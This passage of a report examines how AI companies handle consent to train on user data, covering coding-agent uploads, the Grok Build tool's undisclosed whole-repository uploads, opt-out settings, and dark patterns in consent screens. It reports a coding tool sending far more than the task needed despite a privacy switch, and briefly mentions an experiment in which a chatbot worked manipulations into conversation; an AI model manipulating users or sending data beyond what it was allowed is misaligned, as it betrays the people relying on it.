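Even so, the episode shows how much bargaining power matters. Anthropic had said that 30-day storage on its own servers was necessary for safety, then found another way to do the monitoring after banks and other large companies objected. The new design may be harder to run, and it relies on customers to investigate their own staff, so the original rule was not necessarily a pretext. But no personal subscriber could have started that negotiation. Gemini's subscribers waited two and a half years longer than ChatGPT's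 users for separate history and training settings, which are much simpler to build than the new monitoring design.

### Free use in return for data

Some providers offer developers free use of an API if they allow training. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API let the company use text sent through the free tier, but not the paid tier, to improve its products. In the same year, OpenAI gave some organisations free daily tokens, the small units of text it charges for, if they shared their API traffic.

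These offers reward developers who agree to share data and leave the ordinary paid service unchanged. They are easier to defend than a surcharge for privacy, at least where the paid price is affordable and the developer understands the exchange. OpenAI also lets organisations limit sharing to particular projects and stop sharing later. For example, a company can share a test project of invented customer complaints and keep the project that handles real ones out of training.

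The exchange is harder to justify when the developer gives the provider other people's words. A student might build a homework helper on a free tier and let 200 classmates use it. The student saves money, but the provider may train on questions from classmates who never saw the offer and may not know which company's model is answering them. The classmates have no account with the provider, so they have no training setting to turn off. If the app handles personal data in Europe, the student may well have to tell the classmates that it shares their questions with the provider and have a legal basis for doing so.

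## What happens to code that a coding agent uploads?

Much of what a coding agent sends to its provider is text the user never typed. If a programmer writes "fix the failing payment test", the agent may read thousands of lines of the project and send those too. A setting that lets the user refuse training therefore covers far more material than it would in a chat, and some of that material belongs to other people.

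### What leaves the machine

The model behind a coding agent usually runs on the provider's servers. A program on the user's computer, often called the *harness*, connects it to the project. When the programmer asks for the payment fix, the harness sends the request to the model with some standing instructions. The model returns a request for the test file, and the harness reads the file and sends its contents. Next the model may request the payment code, a search for every use of a certain function, and a test run. The harness carries out each request and sends back the results, and this continues until the tests pass. A remote model can't work on code it hasn't received, so every agent of this kind has to send at least this much.

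A coding agent uploads files with any private information they contain. Many programmers keep passwords and access keys in a settings file named .env, and an agent that opens this file to find out why a database connection fails will usually upload the passwords too. *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, an essay on the terms that coding agents offered in January 2026, describes a hypothetical user who runs Claude Code in their Documents folder to build a note-taking app. The agent looks through the user's existing notes for guidance, and one of them contains a medical record.

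Command output can reveal more than the code. A failing test may print the customer record it failed on, and an error message may include the address of an internal server. Tools also send context that the user didn't specify. GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's code-hosting service, may collect the code around the cursor, file names, the project's structure and how the user moves between files.

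Large projects don't fit into a single request, so some tools build a search index. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uploads the project in small chunks if the user chooses to index it. Its servers turn each chunk into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that lets software find code with a related meaning. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company discards the readable code used to make the embeddings when the request ends, but it may store the embeddings and file names. Cursor also temporarily keeps encrypted copies of files to speed up later requests. Developers who pay a model company directly and enter their own API key still send everything through Cursor's servers, because Cursor assembles the final prompt there.

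The provider may also keep a log of the whole session, including the prompts, the files the agent read, the commands and the edits. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* points out that a company could remove a password from such a log but could hardly remove the programmer's way of solving problems, which a later model might learn to copy.

Some agents work on a computer in the cloud and need a copy of the project there, but an agent on the user's own machine doesn't, because its harness can fetch files one at a time. It has even less need for the whole *repository*, which is a project's files and the recorded history of every change to them. In July 2026, a researcher found that one agent that runs on the user's machine was uploading whole repositories.

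### The Grok Build uploads

The agent was Grok Build, a command-line tool that developers run by typing in a text window called a terminal. It came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX and also goes by SpaceXAI. SpaceX bought the Cursor editor and has since renamed it Grok Build as well, as *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 30 November. The editor and the terminal tool now share the name, and Cursor's harness runs both, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The July findings concern only the terminal tool as it worked then. Below, "Cursor" means the editor.

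*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026), by a researcher who publishes as cereblab, describes a test of Grok Build version 0.2.93 on a Mac with an ordinary consumer login. Cereblab sent the tool's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet. The traffic was encrypted, but cereblab had set the Mac to trust the proxy's security certificate, so the proxy could decrypt each request and record its contents, size and destination before passing it on. The test projects contained fake passwords, and each file had a unique marker, so a marker in the captured traffic showed which file it came from.

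The proxy recorded two channels, one for the exchange with the model and one for uploading an archive of the session for storage. When the agent opened a .env file, the tool sent the fake passwords in it to xAI unaltered and also included them in the archive.

The storage channel carried much more than that. In one test, cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and not to open any files. The tool uploaded the entire repository anyway, as a *Git bundle*. Git is the program most developers use to record changes, and a bundle is a single file from which it can rebuild a project and its history. Using the captured bundle, cereblab rebuilt all 47 files and the four recorded changes, including the marker in a file the agent had never opened. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

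To test how much the agent would upload, cereblab gave it a 12-gigabyte project of random data, which the agent never read. The agent and the model exchanged 192 kilobytes, while the storage channel carried more than five gigabytes, nearly 28,000 times as much. cereblab stopped recording at that point, so the test doesn't show that all 12 gigabytes would have been uploaded. The uploads also continued after the account had used up its free allowance and the model had stopped answering, so they can't have been necessary for answering the request.

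Other users reported more serious cases. One commenter on cereblab's report found 339 queued uploads in the tool's log, covering four repositories, and in one session the tool had treated the user's entire home directory as the project. The log entries don't prove that the uploads finished. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes someone who started the tool in their home directory and saw it upload their password database, photos and the keys they used to log in to other computers. These accounts are less reliable than cereblab's captures but consistent with them.

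### Why "Improve the model" did not stop the uploads

Grok's settings had a switch labelled "Improve the model". When cereblab turned it off and ran the test again, the tool still uploaded the whole repository, and xAI's server still sent the tool a setting that enabled uploads. The switch controlled whether xAI could train on people's data, not whether the tool uploaded a project or whether xAI stored it.

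Unlike Gemini's old switch, which did more than its users wanted, xAI's did less than many developers would have assumed. Someone with a confidential project might reasonably have turned off the only privacy setting they could find and concluded that the project was safe.

The commenter who found the 339 queue entries reported that a line in the tool's configuration file stopped it from uploading whole repositories, even when other settings were meant to force the uploads. But developers would have had to know about the uploads to use this setting, and cereblab found no mention of them in the installation script or the quick-start guide, though cereblab did not search all of xAI's documentation. A developer's general agreement to AI training is poor evidence of agreement to these uploads. European rules on reading data from a person's device may also apply to such uploads, whatever the company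 did with the code afterwards.

### A deleted password in the history

A repository's history often contains things that its owner believes are gone. For example, a developer might write a database password into config.py and *commit* the file, which records the project's current state in Git. If she later moves the password to a .env file that Git ignores and commits again, config.py no longer shows the password, but the earlier commit still contains it.

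Git still has the March version because it keeps old versions so that people can restore them. If Lena asks an ordinary agent to edit config.py in May, the agent sends the clean file and doesn't see the password unless it searches the history. But a Git bundle contains both versions, and anyone who has it can restore the March file with one command. The .env file stays out of the bundle because Lena never committed it, as The Hacker News notes, though an agent that opens that file will still send it. Telling Git to ignore config.py as well wouldn't remove the versions Git has already recorded.

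Lena has to change the password, because rewriting the history on her own computer would not alter a copy on xAI's servers. Even if xAI deletes its copy, someone may already have seen the password, which is why Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) suggests that affected developers may need to replace their keys and passwords.

### The fix and the promise to delete

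The uploads stopped on 13 July. In six more runs of the same version of the tool, cereblab saw none. xAI's server was now sending the tool a setting that disabled them. The Hacker News reports that another developer saw the same setting on his account, and that a later version, 0.2.99, still contained the upload code. xAI could therefore have turned the uploads back on without anyone installing anything.

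xAI first replied that it never stored code from business customers with zero data retention. It said other users could type the command /privacy to turn off retention and delete what the tool had already sent. cereblab tested the command and found that it controlled what xAI kept, but not what the tool sent. Musk then promised that all data uploaded before that point would be "completely and utterly deleted".

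Two days later the company published the tool's source code and said it had turned off default retention for all users on 12 July. Willison looked through the code and found remnants of the upload functions, which seemed to be disabled.

In the same announcement, SpaceXAI said it had respected people's choice whenever they disabled uploads. This is hard to reconcile with cereblab's test unless "disabled" refers only to the less visible controls. CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement* reads the statement that way, as referring to users who turned uploads off within the tool itself. If so, the statement may be accurate, but it doesn't cover people who relied on the "Improve the model" switch.

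Publishing the tool's source code lets outsiders check what it sends, but not what remains on xAI's servers. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reported that no independent audit had confirmed the deletion. According to CyberInsider, xAI had not said how many people the uploads affected, how long it had stored their code or whether it would notify them.

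The evidence doesn't show that xAI trained a model on the uploaded code. cereblab acknowledges this, since a proxy on the user's computer can't record what happens after the data arrives, including whether any employee read the code. Musk said that keeping some data helps with debugging. Gergely rejects this explanation in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, a newsletter for software engineers, because a project's history is no use for debugging the tool but could be useful for training. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't establish that xAI trained on the code.

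Whether xAI could have trained on the uploaded code under its terms also depends on whether the user had opted out. As cereblab reads it, xAI's consumer policy allowed training unless people opted out, so using code from those who hadn't might have been within the terms. Training on code from users who had opted out would have broken a promise to them, but no one has shown that this happened.

xAI has since added a consent screen, which Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) lists among changes to the company's documentation on 28 July. xAI describes it as a screen on which users of the terminal tool can allow the company to retain data "to improve the product and model". Asking is a clear improvement. But the question seems to combine fixing bugs with training, so a developer willing to help with one may have to accept both. On the Grok website, people who use Build mode to make an app can't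 use Private Chats, which xAI otherwise keeps out of training.

Grok Build seems to have been unusual in uploading a repository bundle. The Hacker News reports that in cereblab's comparison of coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex did not upload one. Gemini's tool sent none while idle, but it reached its usage limit before cereblab could finish a realistic test. All of these tools still send the files they open.

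### What the other tools let users refuse

The table covers individual plans. These terms change often, so it dates them where possible.

| Tool | Does the provider train on code from sessions? | How to refuse | What refusal costs or leaves in place | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Yes, by default | Privacy settings | No loss of features | From 24 April 2026 |
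| Claude Code | The user chooses | Claude's privacy settings | No loss of features; 30-day retention instead of five years | January 2026 |
| OpenAI Codex | Yes, by default | ChatGPT's data controls | No way to delete a single session from OpenAI's servers | January 2026 |
| Cursor, with Privacy Mode | No | Turn Privacy Mode on | Cursor may store some code to run features | September 2026 |
| Cursor, with Privacy Mode (Legacy) | No | An older mode, apparently now only for enterprises | No cloud agents, memories or Grok Bot | August 2026 |
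| Gemini CLI | Depends on the account | The /privacy command leads to the terms | No way to delete a single session | January 2026 |
| Google Antigravity | Yes, by default on personal plans, according to a user | "Enable Telemetry" setting, according to a forum reply | Not clear | Undated |
| Grok Build terminal tool | If the user allows retention | Consent screen, /privacy or /settings | The tool still sends the files it opens | July 2026 |

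GitHub made the largest recent change to a default. Its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) gave users about a month's notice, on 25 March, that GitHub would train on data from individual Copilot plans unless they opted out. People who had earlier refused to let GitHub collect this data for product improvement did not have to refuse again, but everyone else had to find the setting to opt out.

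In its announcement, GitHub promised not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning it won't collect training data from the private projects it stores. But when someone uses Copilot on a private project, the code that Copilot processes can enter the training data unless that person has opted out. A developer who uses Copilot every day could contribute much of a private project this way within a few months. GitHub may also share the data with Microsoft, though not with outside model companies.

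Before turning to customers, GitHub trained on coding sessions from Microsoft's own employees. It said programmers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages, and gave this as its reason for wanting customers' data. The announcement gave no figures, but the result supports the view that coding sessions make good training data. People who opt out keep every Copilot feature, so GitHub evidently doesn't need their data to run the service for them.

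Claude Code offers the same choice on training and storage as the Claude chatbot, but chatbot users can also delete a single conversation. According to *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, in January 2026 Claude Code had no page where users could see which sessions Anthropic stored or delete one, and neither did Codex or Gemini. A developer who had agreed to training and then let the agent read a medical record by mistake could remove it only by closing the account, or by turning training off and waiting 30 days, even if they were happy to keep contributing nearly all of their other sessions. The essay attributes such gaps mainly to how quickly companies were releasing these tools, and suggests that most people should opt out until the companies fix the gaps.

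Google's terms for its coding tools are harder to work out. A command in Gemini CLI, its terminal agent, leads to long terms that differ by account type. On the free tier, Google separates sessions from the user's identity, so it can't find them later to delete them. Google advises individuals not to submit anything confidential.

Antigravity, Google's code editor, has a setting called "Enable Telemetry". A reply in *Antigravity privacy*, a thread on Google's developer forum, describes turning it off as the main way to prevent training. Telemetry normally means technical reports such as crash logs, so a user could easily leave the setting on without suspecting that it covered their code. In another thread, *Data privacy for commercial use*, someone who planned to sell the software they built wrote that, as they read the terms, Google exempted business Workspace and Google Cloud accounts from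 training, but Antigravity didn't yet accept Workspace logins. Even subscribers to the most expensive personal plan had to use a personal account, on which training was the default.

Some companies offer developers something in return for their data. In 2025 JetBrains, which makes programming tools, offered free licences to companies that agreed to share detailed data about their developers' work, including code. It also turned sharing on by default for individuals with free non-commercial licences, who could opt out. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* speculates that subscriptions to coding agents may be a hidden version of this exchange, because they cost much less than the same use through an API. If so, the price difference would roughly indicate the data's value. But a company may also discount subscriptions just to win customers.

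### Cursor's privacy modes

Cursor once bundled features with permission to train on users' code, much like Gemini. In a 2025 post on Cursor's forum, *Intermediate privacy mode for background agents and memories*, a user complained that two important features worked only with privacy turned off, which also allowed Cursor to train on their code. Background agents work on a task in the cloud while the programmer does something else, and memories carry facts about a project from one session to the next. Both need storage, which the user didn't object to. They asked Cursor to separate storage from training because they couldn't justify charging the subscription to their employer without those features.

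Cursor's newer Privacy Mode separates storing code from training on it. Users can have background agents and memories while Cursor keeps their code out of training, according to a forum reply to Aaron_Bacchi in *Details on Privacy Mode with storage*. The older mode, now called Privacy Mode (Legacy), allows no storage. Defra's *Cursor*, the British environment department's guidance for government developers, lists both modes alongside a standard setting with privacy off.

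Anyone who wants Cursor to store nothing still has to do without some features. Cloud agents don't work in Legacy mode, and neither does Grok Bot, a newer assistant that SpaceX offers through Cursor accounts. The reason may be technical, since an agent can't work overnight in the cloud on a project that no cloud computer holds. Some other restrictions seem to have been accidental. In *Dashboard Settings crashes for Legacy Privacy Mode users*, a Cursor employee confirms that a bug crashed the settings page for people in Legacy mode and stopped them from applying for the student plan. A user in *Privacy Mode stuck on Legacy in Cursor IDE* says Legacy mode is now open only to enterprises. If that's right, individuals can no longer refuse storage, though they can still refuse training.

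Even in Cursor's Privacy Mode, the model company may store a prompt for investigation if an automated check flags it as possible abuse. When Privacy Mode is off, Cursor may train on prompts, edits and code from the project, and may pass prompts to the company whose model the user selects.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor in August did not immediately change these terms. ConductAtlas' *Cursor data use privacy overview* recorded that on 9 September Cursor still promised not to train on customers' data in Privacy Mode. In *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, yu-iskw asked whose rules covered Grok Bot and was told that people who reach it through a Cursor account get Cursor's privacy settings, not xAI's general policy. Developers who now use Grok Build therefore need to check which account and terms apply to them.

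### Code that belongs to someone else

All of these settings record the account holder's choice, but that person often doesn't own the code. In most countries, an employer owns the rights to code its staff write as part of their job. An employee who uses a personal Copilot plan at work can agree to training on their own behalf, but normally has no authority to agree for the employer. On a business plan, the organisation makes that decision in its contract with the provider.

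Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* requires staff to use the university's own Copilot licences when working on its code. They may use a personal plan only if they have turned training off and obtained written approval in advance. Approval makes sense even with training off, because the code still goes to an outside company. GitHub excludes enterprise customers' repositories from training, which protects some employers whose staff use personal plans. A small firm that keeps its code in an ordinary GitHub account, or with a different service, apparently doesn't get that protection.

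A freelancer whose contract forbids sharing a client's code with outsiders may break it as soon as an agent uploads a file, whether or not anyone trains on the code. During the Grok Build uploads, a freelancer who asked for help with one file could have handed over the client's whole project, including work by people who had left years before. Turning off "Improve the model" would not have prevented this. Such a freelancer needs the client's permission to use the tool at all, and the client can only make an informed decision if someone knows what the tool sends.

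Code with several authors is harder to protect because Copilot's opt-out applies to each user, not the project. If three friends write an app in a private repository and two of them opt out, GitHub can still train on sessions in which the third works on the other two's code. They would all have to opt out, and check that anyone who joined later had done the same. Cursor handles this better for teams on a shared plan, where one privacy setting applies to every member. Neither approach covers a co-author who opens the project in a different company's tool. The problem is smaller for open-source projects, whose authors have already published the code and let others copy it, though developers disagree about whether training respects the conditions in their licences.

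Repositories also contain personal data about people other than the developer who uploads them. A developer might test an invoice program on a file of real customer data. Like the classmates who used the student's homework helper, those customers never saw a training setting, and the developer's click can't count as their consent under the GDPR. Git also adds the author's name and email address to every commit, so uploading a whole repository sends the names and email addresses of everyone who contributed.

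## How far does interface design decide what people agree to?

Two companies can offer the same choice about training on the same terms and get very different answers, because one asks a plain question with two equally prominent buttons and the other leaves training on by default in a menu that few people open. Experiments on cookie banners show how large such differences can be. Research on AI settings is newer, and most of it describes what companies write and what users say, so it can't yet provide an estimate of the effect.

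### Six ways to steer an answer

*Preselection* means the company fills in the answer before the user sees the question. ChatGPT's training switch is on by default, which Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025) class as preselection in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*.

*Obstruction* makes refusing harder than agreeing. For example, ChatGPT users agreed to training by default, but before April 2024 they needed a web form to refuse it without losing their history. According to Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT*, OpenAI buried this option in its documentation and didn't promote it.

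*Forced action*, the dark pattern closest to bundled consent, makes people do something extra to get what they came for. Ali and colleagues classify ChatGPT's old link between chat history and model training as forced action.

A *misleading label* gives people the wrong idea of what a setting does. "Improve the model for everyone" is accurate, but it mentions the benefit and not the data. The text beside it added that sharing "makes ChatGPT better for you and everyone who uses it". King and colleagues argue that this wording plays on guilt, since refusing seems to let other people down. OpenAI also tells users that sharing content makes its models better at "solving your specific problems". That is doubtful for any one person, whose chats are a tiny part of the training data. The label can also mislead people who refuse. Notebookcheck warns that they may think turning off the setting is enough,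 although memories, connected apps and safety checks continue as before. A similar mistake was more serious for Grok Build's users, who turned off a switch with nearly the same name while the tool kept uploading their projects.

Unequal buttons make one answer easier to see than the other. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up, for example, had a large black "Accept" button and a faint "Not now".

*Nagging* means repeating a question until the person gives in. A "Not now" button is often a sign of it, because it lets people postpone the question but not say no. Anthropic's button let users postpone answering only until the October deadline. Whether this was nagging depends on how often the pop-up came back, since a reminder every morning would go beyond fair notice of a deadline and become pressure.

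### What the experiments on consent screens found

The best evidence on design comes from websites. All three of the main experiments are older than ChatGPT, and none tested an AI product.

The largest of these studies, *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019), tested different cookie notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping and product-review website from November 2018 to March 2019. The visitors didn't know at first that they were in a study. In the most relevant part, about 36,000 of them each saw one of nine notices. Some notices had one button and some had two. Others listed kinds of cookies, or the companies behind them, each with a box that was already ticked for some visitors and empty for others.

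*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) describes a much smaller experiment that followed people through their ordinary browsing. Forty volunteers in the United States, most of them young and university-educated, installed a browser extension that added a consent pop-up to every fourth page they visited. Every volunteer saw each of eight designs four times, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers to different designs.

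Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested designs that pressure people to buy something. They offered American adults a data protection and identity theft plan and told them only afterwards that the offer was part of an experiment. A control group had a plain choice to accept or decline. The mild design recommended accepting and put the option to decline on a further screen. The aggressive design added more screens before people could decline. The acceptance rates in the table come from slides that Strahilevitz (2022) prepared for California's privacy regulator.

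| Experiment | Change in the design | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Utz and colleagues | Boxes ticked in advance, phone and tablet users | From under 0.1% to about 30% of visitors accepting everything |
| Utz and colleagues | Boxes ticked in advance, desktop users | From under 0.1% to about 10% |
| Utz and colleagues | The only button, "Accept", highlighted | From 39% to 51% on mobile devices, and from 21% to 27% on desktop |
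| Nouwens and colleagues | "Reject all" moved off the first page | Up by 22 to 23 percentage points |
| Nouwens and colleagues | Purposes or companies listed on the first page | Down by about 9 to 20 percentage points |
| Luguri and Strahilevitz | Mild dark patterns | From 11% to 26% |
| Luguri and Strahilevitz | Aggressive dark patterns | From 11% to 42%, or 37% if people who quit count as refusing |

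Ticking the boxes in advance had by far the largest effect. The percentages in the table include the many visitors who ignored the notice, on a site that about 85 per cent of visitors normally left within ten seconds. Among visitors who clearly accepted or declined every category of cookie, 84 per cent accepted when the boxes started ticked, compared with 0.16 per cent (about two people out of 1,239) when they started empty.

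A single website could be unusual, so Utz and colleagues compared their results with three million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies consent notices to other sites. On those notices, 99 per cent of people accepted when every box was ticked in advance, and 6 per cent did when none was. Each website chose its own design, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiment, but it shows the same pattern across about 2,000 sites.

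The smaller experiment helps explain why a setting's position matters so much. Nouwens and colleagues found that 93 per cent of interactions with the pop-ups never went past the first page. A banner that people could ignore and a barrier that blocked the page produced the same rate of acceptance, although people ignored the banner far more often. A chatbot's training switch is usually at least two steps away from the conversation, in a menu that nobody needs to open to chat.

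But visitors to the German site who saw a long list of ticked boxes refused about as often as those who had a plain "Decline" button, even though refusing everything took five or six extra clicks. This surprised Utz and colleagues, who took it to mean that people who want to refuse will put in the effort. Defaults seem to affect mainly people who have no strong view or haven't noticed the question.

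Defaults probably affect choices about AI training in the same direction, but these percentages are not a reliable guide to the size of the effect for chatbots. It could be smaller because a subscriber with two years of chats in an account has much more at stake, and more time to find the settings, than a visitor who sees a cookie notice on the way to a product review. It could also be larger because a training switch is inside a menu, while a cookie notice appears on the screen.

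The last row of the table doesn't show how much people lose by leaving. Some people in the aggressive group quit the survey and lost almost nothing. A company that pushes its customers too hard may also drive them away, which gives it a reason for restraint. That reason is weaker for a company whose chatbot holds a customer's past work, because leaving means giving up that work or moving it elsewhere.

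### What companies write about training

King and colleagues studied what users could learn about training if they tried. They collected 28 documents, starting with the May 2025 privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and following links from each policy and each chatbot's screens. They labelled each passage by hand according to what it said about collecting, storing and training on chats, and a second team member checked every document.

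Important facts were often missing from the main privacy policy. To find out what OpenAI did with chats, the researchers had to read six documents, four of which were FAQ pages. They also found that most companies email customers about large changes to the main policy but not about changes to these secondary pages. A user could therefore read the privacy policy and every email about it without learning that the rules for training had changed.

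The study's own results show how unclear the documents were. Its text says that all six companies trained on chats by default, but its summary table marks Amazon as "Not Specified", because Amazon's policies were silent and the researchers had to rely on a notice in the chatbot. The text also says that Google gave no clear way to opt out, while the table records one. (Gemini did have a switch, so the table is right on this point.)

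King and colleagues conclude that most users will not opt out unless a company prompts them to or makes opting out very easy. This is a reasonable inference from decades of research on defaults. But they read policies and did not observe users, so they can't say how many people have left a training switch on, or why.

### The fear that refusing costs features

People may agree to training because they expect a penalty for refusing, even when there is none. The German cookie study found this expectation in a short survey. Of 94 people who said what they thought would happen if they clicked "Decline", 28 expected the website to shut them out and another 17 expected parts of it to stop working, but the site did neither. Those who answered were a tiny, self-selected share of the visitors, but their worry was sensible, since other websites did block people who refused.

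Chatbot users have similar worries. On r/ChatGPT, the largest Reddit forum on chatbots, some users suspected that opting out of training had kept them from getting voice chat or logging in to the iPhone app. One wondered whether OpenAI had broken the scrolling on purpose to punish people who didn't share their data. These examples come from a study by Ali and colleagues, who collected about 2.5 million posts from the forum written between December 2022 and July 2024. They trained a classifier, used it to pick out 30,240 posts on security and privacy, and read 440 posts closely to identify themes.

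The researchers compared accounts with training on and off and found no difference in features, so they class these fears as misconceptions. But the fears had a basis in experience, because people who refused through ChatGPT's old switch did lose their chat history. One subscriber to the paid Plus plan complained, probably with good reason, that they had to keep chat history on to use the code interpreter, a data analysis tool, and so couldn't use it on anything sensitive.

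A bundle can therefore keep affecting people's choices after the company has removed it. Someone who learned in 2023 that refusing training meant losing their chats may still believe it, and the current switch won't correct that belief unless its label explains that people can now refuse without losing anything. This would take only one sentence. A company that leaves it out continues to benefit from the old arrangement, even if it doesn't intend to.

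The Reddit study can't show how common such fears are. People who post about privacy differ from people who don't, and only 1.2 per cent of the posts were about security and privacy. About a ninth of those posts concerned transparency and control.

### Bringing the switch into view

Researchers observed people using an AI training control in one recent, very small study. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built a copy of ChatGPT's interface and gave ten computer science students ordinary tasks, such as summarising text and drafting emails, with material that included names, addresses and social security numbers. They didn't tell the students that the study was about privacy.

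In the first session, students could refuse training only through the settings menu, as in the real product. They concentrated on their tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In the second session, a panel opened beside the chat whenever they tried to send a message containing certain personal details. It highlighted the details, offered to remove or disguise them, and linked to ChatGPT's own training and memory settings. With the panel, students became more aware of the training opt-out and used it more.

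This suggests that some people leave training on because they can't see the switch while deciding what to type, but the evidence is thin. Every student used the plain version first, so some of the change may have come from practice or from guessing what the study was about. The panel also showed a warning about sensitive information alongside the switch, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the warning and how much from the shortcut. If computer science students overlooked the setting, other users may well overlook it more often, but a sample of ten is too small to establish that either.

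Researchers have also begun to test how chatbots can steer people through conversation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot worked ten manipulations into two everyday tasks, for instance by nudging people towards one of two hotels. The experiment did not involve training settings, but a company could have its chatbot ask for permission to train in the middle of a friendly conversation. Studies of cookie banners would be a poor guide to how people would respond.

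### Anthropic's pop-up

Anthropic's change of terms in August 2025 is the clearest case of people criticizing the design of users' choice about AI training. Until then, Anthropic had trained on Claude users' chats only if those users had explicitly agreed. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms.

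Anthropic told existing users about the training setting in a pop-up. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* reproduced the screen and objected to its design. The "Accept" button was large and black, while the switch for training was small, already on, and introduced with the words "You can help". "Not now" was faint, and the instructions for changing the setting later were hard to find.

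The screen also combined two decisions. Pressing "Accept" meant accepting Anthropic's new consumer terms, while the switch controlled whether Anthropic could train on the user's chats. A user who opened Claude to finish a cover letter and pressed "Accept" to clear the screen, without changing the switch, agreed to training and five-year storage. To refuse training, a user had to notice the switch, turn it off, and then press the same "Accept" button.

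Refusing took only one more click than agreeing, so the pop-up did little to obstruct people who had read it. It was powerful because many people were likely not to read it. In the cookie experiments, a pre-selected answer had a far greater effect than a highlighted button. The pop-up used both, and it appeared when people wanted to get on with something else.

Anthropic presented the change as a new choice for users. It said their data would help it detect scams and abuse, with fewer false alarms about harmless conversations, and would make later models better at coding and reasoning. It also said users were always in control of the setting and could change it at any time. In one respect it treated its users better than OpenAI did, because it asked all of them to choose, while ChatGPT users have to find the setting themselves.

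Anthropic's reasons for wanting the data don't explain why the switch started on. It could have asked the same question with the switch off, or with two equal buttons for "Allow training" and "Don't allow training", and kept the new terms on a separate screen. Fewer users would probably have agreed, but each agreement would have been stronger evidence of a deliberate choice. Anthropic's later summary, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, reassures users that its commitments haven't changed and that they can control whether their conversations improve its models. Users had this control before August 2025 too, but the default then was not to allow training.

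Anthropic calls the pop-up a choice, while King and colleagues count it as training by default. Both descriptions are fair, because users could not put off answering for long and Anthropic had preselected the option to allow training. The Decoder goes further and says the design clearly fails European standards for consent, but that would matter legally only if Anthropic relied on consent as its legal basis for training in Europe.

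### Reports of refusals that didn't last

A refusal has little effect if it doesn't last. In September 2026, users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, reported that ChatGPT's training switch had come back on after they had turned it off. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) collected their accounts. One user had noted when they turned it off, another had turned it off the week before, and a third found it on again after renewing a subscription and updating the app. Other people in the discussion, several of them in the EU, said theirs had stayed off for months or years. The Reddit study includes an earlier complaint from someone who said a policy update had reversed their choice.

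Nobody has established what caused the reported resets. An OpenAI employee replied that the company takes great care to respect people's privacy, but didn't explain what the users had seen. According to OpenAI's *Does the "Improve the model for everyone" setting sync*, the setting belongs to the account, not the device, so a new phone shouldn't affect it. Someone who has two accounts, or sometimes uses ChatGPT without signing in, might see a different setting and mistake it for a reset. A fault triggered by a lapsed subscription would produce the same complaint. OpenAI could settle most cases by showing users a dated record of every change to the setting.

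The same week, a developer, Edoardo Contente, argued in a widely shared thread that OpenAI's two ways of opting out, a switch in the app and a form in the privacy portal, made it look as if the company might still train on the data of people who had used only the switch. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false", and according to the company's documentation, either one is enough. Contente was wrong about the rule, but it is a poor sign for a control if people who follow these matters closely can't tell whether they have used it correctly.

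### What an opt-out rate could prove

AI companies publish few figures on how many users refuse training, and even an exact figure would be easy to misread. If a company announced that 5 per cent of its users had opted out, some of the other 95 per cent would be glad to help and some would be indifferent. Others would never have found the switch, or would have left it on because they thought they would lose voice chat if they turned it off. The figure wouldn't show how large any of these groups is.

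The refusal rate would also depend on whom the company counted. It might be many times higher among people who opened the settings page than among all account holders. In the German cookie study, the acceptance rate for one set of ticked boxes was 84 per cent when people who ignored the notice were left out, and well under a third when they were included.

A high consent rate from a poorly designed screen reflects the design more than what users want. Cookie banners are an example. In 2018 Quantcast, which supplies consent pop-ups, announced that more than 90 per cent of users had consented. Nouwens and colleagues later collected 279 of its pop-ups from popular British websites and checked whether consent took a positive act, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no box was ticked in advance. About a quarter met all three conditions. Quantcast did better than its four main competitors, and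 across all five companies 12 per cent of pop-ups passed.

A company could test what its users prefer by randomly assigning new users to three groups. Training would be on by default for the first group and off by default for the second, while the third would have to choose between two equally prominent buttons with neither selected. If 5 per cent of the first group turned training off and 5 per cent of the second turned it on, nearly everyone would have kept the default, and the company would learn little from either figure about what people want. The third group's choices would be the best guide to that, provided the company told them on the same screen that they would lose nothing by refusing.

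Google has separated history from training in Gemini, which provides a rougher test. If many users turn training off in the coming months, tying the two together must have kept them from doing so before. A low number would prove very little, because Google is carrying over users' old settings and they may never notice the new one.

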